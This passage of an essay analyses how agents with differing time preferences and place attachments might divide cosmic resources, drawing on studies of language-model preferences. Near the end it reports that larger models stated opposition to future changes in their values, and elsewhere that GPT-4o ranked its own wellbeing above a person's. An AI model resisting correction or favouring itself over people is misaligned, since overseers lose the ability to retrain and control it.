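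Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models an even simpler test. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, still chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Only frontier models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time.

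Instructions and changes to a model's internals can also make it more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed the internal activity of the Qwen model, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

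Bargaining also depends on how strongly a model prefers one thing to another, because a ranking alone is not enough to calculate a value measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rank options fairly consistently, but that the strength of their preferences is unstable.

These choices about money, and similar ones about human lives, don't show what an advanced AI system would want from distant galaxies. The models weren't going to receive the money, and they may have been repeating the kind of financial advice they saw in training. Someone who wants $1,000 now may plan to invest it, and so may care a great deal about the future. When *Utility Engineering* asked models to compare different numbers of lives, the value they placed on lives often rose with the logarithm of the number, so each doubling added the same value. Those are steeply diminishing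 returns, but a system that controlled a galaxy might not value a second one in the same way.

### Would AI systems trained alike want different things?

The evidence is mixed on whether models' values become more similar as the models become more capable. *Utility Engineering* compared how models ranked and weighted a wide range of outcomes, and found that they do. The researchers suspect this is because developers train models on much of the same data. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models by making them carry out the tasks they chose. The models shared some preferences, such as preferring technical work to real estate work, and the more capable models' preferences were stronger and more coherent.

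Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found much less agreement. They had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's answers were fairly stable, but answers differed widely between models, even about which preferences were most likely. This is weaker evidence about the models' own values, because the study used them as stand-ins for survey respondents.

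Developers could also make their systems differ on purpose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that risk aversion varied between developers' models, and that further training could set it to a chosen level in one open-weight model. If similar methods worked for advanced systems, a developer might be able to build one that cared about distant galaxies and had little interest in Earth.

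If two AI systems end up with similar values, the result depends on whether they care who gets the resources. If both want the universe to contain as much knowledge as possible, whoever produces it, they have nothing to trade and no reason to fight. But if each wants as many copies of *itself* as possible, they have the same weights and completely opposed interests, like Annie and Bob with their rival gods. The answers in *Utility Engineering* don't show which case is more likely. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which is a self-interested preference, but it also valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

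### Could reflection and great wealth make values more alike?

Few people today have values that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why such values could become much more common. People might adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent advisers. And if people became very wealthy, they would spend mostly on wants with slowly diminishing returns.

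These wants don't have to be altruistic. Someone might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want as many shrines to themselves as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, which suggests that great wealth doesn't by itself make people mainly altruistic, though it could still make their wants linear in resources.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider mutual gains especially unlikely between parties with such values. The main obstacle is that the parties may have the same weights. Reflection could make people's weights more similar even while their aims moved further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Two people who want to maximise pleasure might each come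 to want every star used for a different kind of mind. They would have nothing to gain from dividing the stars by location, and each might see little value in what the other built.

But this may describe only a minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear values, then only about one person in ten does. The other nine might be satisfied with a tiny fraction of the galaxies, leaving the linear minority to compete for the rest.

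The timing of a bargain could therefore matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who bargained now might get most of what they want from goods with steeply diminishing returns. If they waited until they were already very rich, they would want more of everything and be much harder to satisfy. Despite these difficulties, MacAskill still considers trade between groups the most likely route to a future close to the best possible, as he writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

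### Does competition favour agents who plan far ahead?

Competition could make patient agents dominant even if nobody changed their values. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Coming* (2018) that organisms and cultures have always competed to control the future, but almost entirely through short-term behaviour. Animals evolved brains that could plan part of a chase, farmers learned to plan a year ahead, and organisations today can make modest plans a few years ahead. If competition continues, Hanson expects it to favour those that can plan further ahead, until agents who care about the distant future dominate. He calls the time when their dominance begins "Long View Day".

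This goes further than saying that capital tends to pass to the most patient savers, because an agent must also plan well over the long term. Hanson thinks one obstacle is that planners face poor incentives. A failed five-year plan can wreck someone's career, but the author of a fifty-year plan may have retired before it fails. Another is that people with short-term views control most organisations. He suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting competition select those that plan best, though he admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of people now alive.

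Competition could also make agents want the same resources for different reasons. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't have to work or eat, but someone who cares about the next decade does. The further ahead agents plan, the more they have to worry about rivals. So two agents with entirely different final goals may both want the most productive resources early, just as settlers and utilitarians may both want the launch site in the solar system.

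This selection works only while competition continues. A reader replied to Hanson that competition between states has been weak since 1945 because the great powers have discouraged conquest, so badly run states have survived. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that patient values may not have time to win if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last.

A secure division could protect less competitive values. If a party that loves Earth has a reliable right to keep it, that party doesn't need to grow as fast as its rivals. Its share of all resources may shrink to almost nothing as others settle distant galaxies, but it would still have what it wanted. Without that right, a faster-growing rival might eventually be strong enough to take Earth.

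### What happens to the gains as values converge?

The gains depend only on the ratio of the higher discount rate to the lower one, by the earlier formula for two constant rates. The table shows what could happen to this ratio if Jonas and Mara reflected before dividing the hot spring.

| Change in values | Jonas's rate | Mara's rate | Value difference *d* | Score for each side | Gain over an even chance of everything |
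|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Jonas moves halfway towards Mara | 1.5% | 1% | 0.15 | 0.57 | 14% |
| Jonas almost reaches Mara's rate | 1.05% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 2% |
| Both rates halve | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.62 | 24% |
| Both rates fall by 0.9 points | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 69% |
| Neither discounts | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

The gain can grow even when both parties become more patient. If both rates fall by 0.9 percentage points, the gap between them stays the same but the ratio rises from 2 to 11, and the gain almost triples. The gain disappears only if the two rates become equal, or if both become so low that neither party discounts noticeably before the spring runs dry.

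If one side moves halfway towards the other's weights on place, every gap between their weights halves, and so does *d*. In the 100-to-1 example, the side that moves then weights near and far resources equally, *d* falls from 0.98 to 0.49, and the best score that both can reach falls from 0.99 to 0.66.

Because the Milky Way has only about a billionth of the starlight within reach, a tiny change in how much someone cares about each distant star can have the same effect. Suppose a party with linear values is bargaining with an equally strong rival who doesn't care about location. If the party values a unit of distant energy at a ten-billionth of a unit in the Milky Way, both sides can score 0.92. At a billionth, they can score 0.67. At a hundred-millionth, they can score only 0.52, so nearly all the gain is gone even though the party still cares far more about energy at home.

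### Why might the differences last?

Many people may not want to reflect in a way that could change their basic values. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would see such reflection as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealised self as alien and undesirable. Some might reflect only within limits, for instance asking an AI adviser how best to protect the environment but never whether to protect it. Politicians already do something similar when they choose advisers who broadly share their worldview.

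Someone who knew what they would conclude after reflection might still not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person buying a birthday present for their partner. The person suspects that, after countless years of thought, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would probably buy the present anyway.

Attachment to a place may survive for the same reason. Better advice can correct a false belief about Jerusalem or the Ganges, but someone can love a place without having any false beliefs about it. People who grow up on Earth may also keep forming such attachments. This seems to me a more durable source of difference than impatience, since impatient agents can lose resources directly through competition, and impatience may partly reflect a shortage of money. But the attachment has to come with very little interest in the rest of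 the universe, and great wealth could increase that interest even if the love of the place remained.

Agents may also be able to preserve their values or bind their successors. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, although these were only stated preferences, not resistance to retraining. A group might use an AI system to protect the group's values for its descendants. Or two groups could agree to divide the resources while they still wanted different things, if they could find a way to enforce the agreement.

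A binding agreement can fix how resources are divided without preserving the values the division was based on. Suppose a party that wants only the Milky Way gives up every other galaxy, and its descendants then decide that location doesn't matter. By their standards, they hold only a billionth of what they could have had. Their rival has no reason to give anything back, because both sides now want the same resources.

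A party that foresees this might keep some distant galaxies as insurance. If it sees a 10% chance that its descendants will stop caring about location, and wants to satisfy whichever values they have, it should place about 10% of the total value on the distant galaxies. In a bargain between equally strong sides, it would then keep about 9% of those galaxies, and each side would score 0.91 instead of almost 1. If it thought the chance was 50%, it would keep a third of them, and each side would score 0.67.
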